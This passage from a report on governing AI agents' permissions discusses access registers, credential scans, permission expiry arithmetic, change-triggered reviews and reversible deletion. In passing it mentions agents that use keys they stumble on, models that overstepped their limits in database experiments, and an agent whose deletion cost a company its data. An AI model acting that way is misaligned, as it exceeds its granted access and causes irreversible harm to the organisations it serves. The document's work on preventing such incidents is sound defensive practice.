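This division of labour is reasonable, but it can fail when the two groups do not share information. Suppose the AI office assigns the documentation assistant to the low tier because it finds that the assistant only answers staff questions. The security team reviews the same assistant as a piece of software and approves its read access to the wiki and the code repository, since many search tools have the same access.

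Both reviews are correct, but neither reviewer has all the facts that together create the risk. The security team may not know that the assistant can run commands and might use a key it finds, which an ordinary search tool would never do. The AI office knows how agents behave but not that the repository contains a key. Because the assistant is in the low tier, it runs commands without anyone's approval.

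OMB gives agencies a way to avoid this problem. Their AI governance boards must include people responsible for cybersecurity, and agencies must update their security policies to account for AI. But a board of senior officials is unlikely to discuss one assistant's access token, so the people who do the reviews need a more direct connection.

The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to an ordinary coding agent, so its security depends on the company's security team and other laws.

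A shared record would be an easy improvement. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a proposal for smaller companies, includes a register of agents and each agent's stated purpose, risk class and permissions in its minimum set of controls. If these were all in one place, the AI office would see when an agent received a new key, and the security team would see when it was put to a new use. Koch and Wellbrock say their framework still needs testing. The record would also be only as accurate as what people enter, and at Amazon even the people responsible for Kiro's role misunderstood what it allowed.

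### Measuring access instead of declaring it

A company can test what an agent can reach instead of relying on declarations. An engineer logs in with the agent's account, searches everything it can read for credentials, and checks what each one opens. To keep the test safe, the engineer should look up a token's permissions rather than try to delete something with it. The engineer should also ask who acts on the agent's output, because a scan of accounts would not have found the risk in Meta's case.

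Searching for keys finds them, as Cloudflare showed when it searched the stolen support data. The evidence that narrowing access then prevents harm is more mixed, both in the database experiment and at the bank that reduced its employees' permissions.

Removing a route to a database prevents an agent from using that route, but it is hard to know how many routes remain and how much damage the agent can do with the access it needs.

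Testing mainly requires staff time. If testing one agent took four hours, testing 200 would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's work. A company could start with the agents that can run commands or write to shared systems, whatever their official tier, and later test assistants that can only search a few public pages.

### Expiry dates and automatic renewal

Expiry dates end permissions that people forget to remove. In the earlier accumulation model, an agent that gained 6 permissions a quarter, each expiring after two quarters, settled at no more than 12 as long as nobody renewed any.

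If people renew a share s of the permissions each time they expire, the average permission lasts 2/(1 − s) quarters, and the agent settles at

6 × 2/(1 − s) = 12/(1 − s).

With half of the permissions renewed, this comes to 24. With 90% renewed, it comes to 120, exactly the model's limit for an agent that loses 5% of its permissions per quarter and has no expiry dates. Expiry dates would therefore lose almost all of their benefit if everybody simply clicked a button to renew.

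To prevent this, a company could renew a permission only if the agent has used it since the last renewal. That would remove many unused permissions, but it would also remove one that the agent needs only for the annual accounts. The agent would then fail when it next worked on the accounts, and staff might give it a broader permission in response. To reduce this problem, the company could warn the agent's owner a week before a permission expires and make it quick to restore temporarily.

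Expiry dates also limit how long a stolen or forgotten token works, which is a more certain benefit than a lower count. They do little about a dangerous permission the agent uses every day.

### Reviews triggered by a change

With annual reviews, an agent's access can grow unnoticed for up to a year. A company can instead review an agent whenever something important changes. Liu and colleagues suggest a review when an agent gets new integrations or wider access to data, or when the company changes how it deploys the agent. Koch and Wellbrock want companies to control changes to prompts, models, tools and the sources an agent reads.

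In Koch and Wellbrock's plan for human resources, a company begins with an agent that answers new employees' questions, then develops it into one that coordinates documents, appointments and access requests. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, and each step may seem small, but an agent that helps arrange other people's access needs a very different review from one that answers questions about parking.

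Reviewing every change to an agent's access would soon become unmanageable. If a company had 50 agents and each gained 6 permissions a quarter, it would face 1,200 reviews a year, or about five every working day. People would probably approve most of them without much thought, as they do with permission prompts. It would be better to review only changes that could raise the stakes, such as access to a new system, the ability to write or delete, a way to send data outside, or the power to issue credentials. An agent's owner could let it read another page in the same wiki without a formal review.

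The reviewer should compare the agent with what the company originally approved, not with last month's version, to avoid repeating NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

A new model needs a different check, because its permissions may be identical to the old model's. The company can run the same tests on both models, including tests in which the agent finds a spare key or a tool stops working. The experiments described earlier give some support for this, since some newer models overstepped less than older ones and others overstepped more. Developers release new models so often that this could mean several rounds of testing a year. Most of the work is in writing the tests, which a company can then rerun with little effort.

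Triggers work only for changes that somebody records. An engineer who pastes a key into the wiki does not submit a request to widen the assistant's access. The vendor may also change how an agent asks for approval, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default. Companies therefore still need occasional full reviews, though perhaps fewer.

### Making deletions reversible

Unlike the other remedies, reversible deletion can limit the damage even if nobody finds the dangerous permission. The system hides deleted data for a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway now uses, before destroying it. This protection has to be outside the agent's control to be useful, because an agent that could also destroy the hidden data would be nearly as dangerous as before.

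In the database tests, agents caused no permanent losses on Cassandra, the database that saves a copy of a table before deleting it. Cassandra differs from the other databases in other ways, so the copies may not be the only reason. PocketOS also recovered its data from Railway's backups, but too late to prevent disruption for its customers.

Keeping deleted data for longer often costs little. If a company deletes 1% of its data each day, keeping that data for another 48 hours takes about 2% more storage. The company may need exceptions for data it has to erase immediately, and someone should practise restoring the copies to find any problems before they are needed.

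Under ARC's scoring, reversible deletion lowers only one of twelve scores, so an agent with a 3 on any other score would stay in Tier 3. In Christiano's terms it can matter much more, because it reduces the lasting harm of a bad decision from a lost database to a few hours' work. But it only helps with things a company can restore. If an agent emails the payroll to the wrong address, the company can't take back the recipient's copy.
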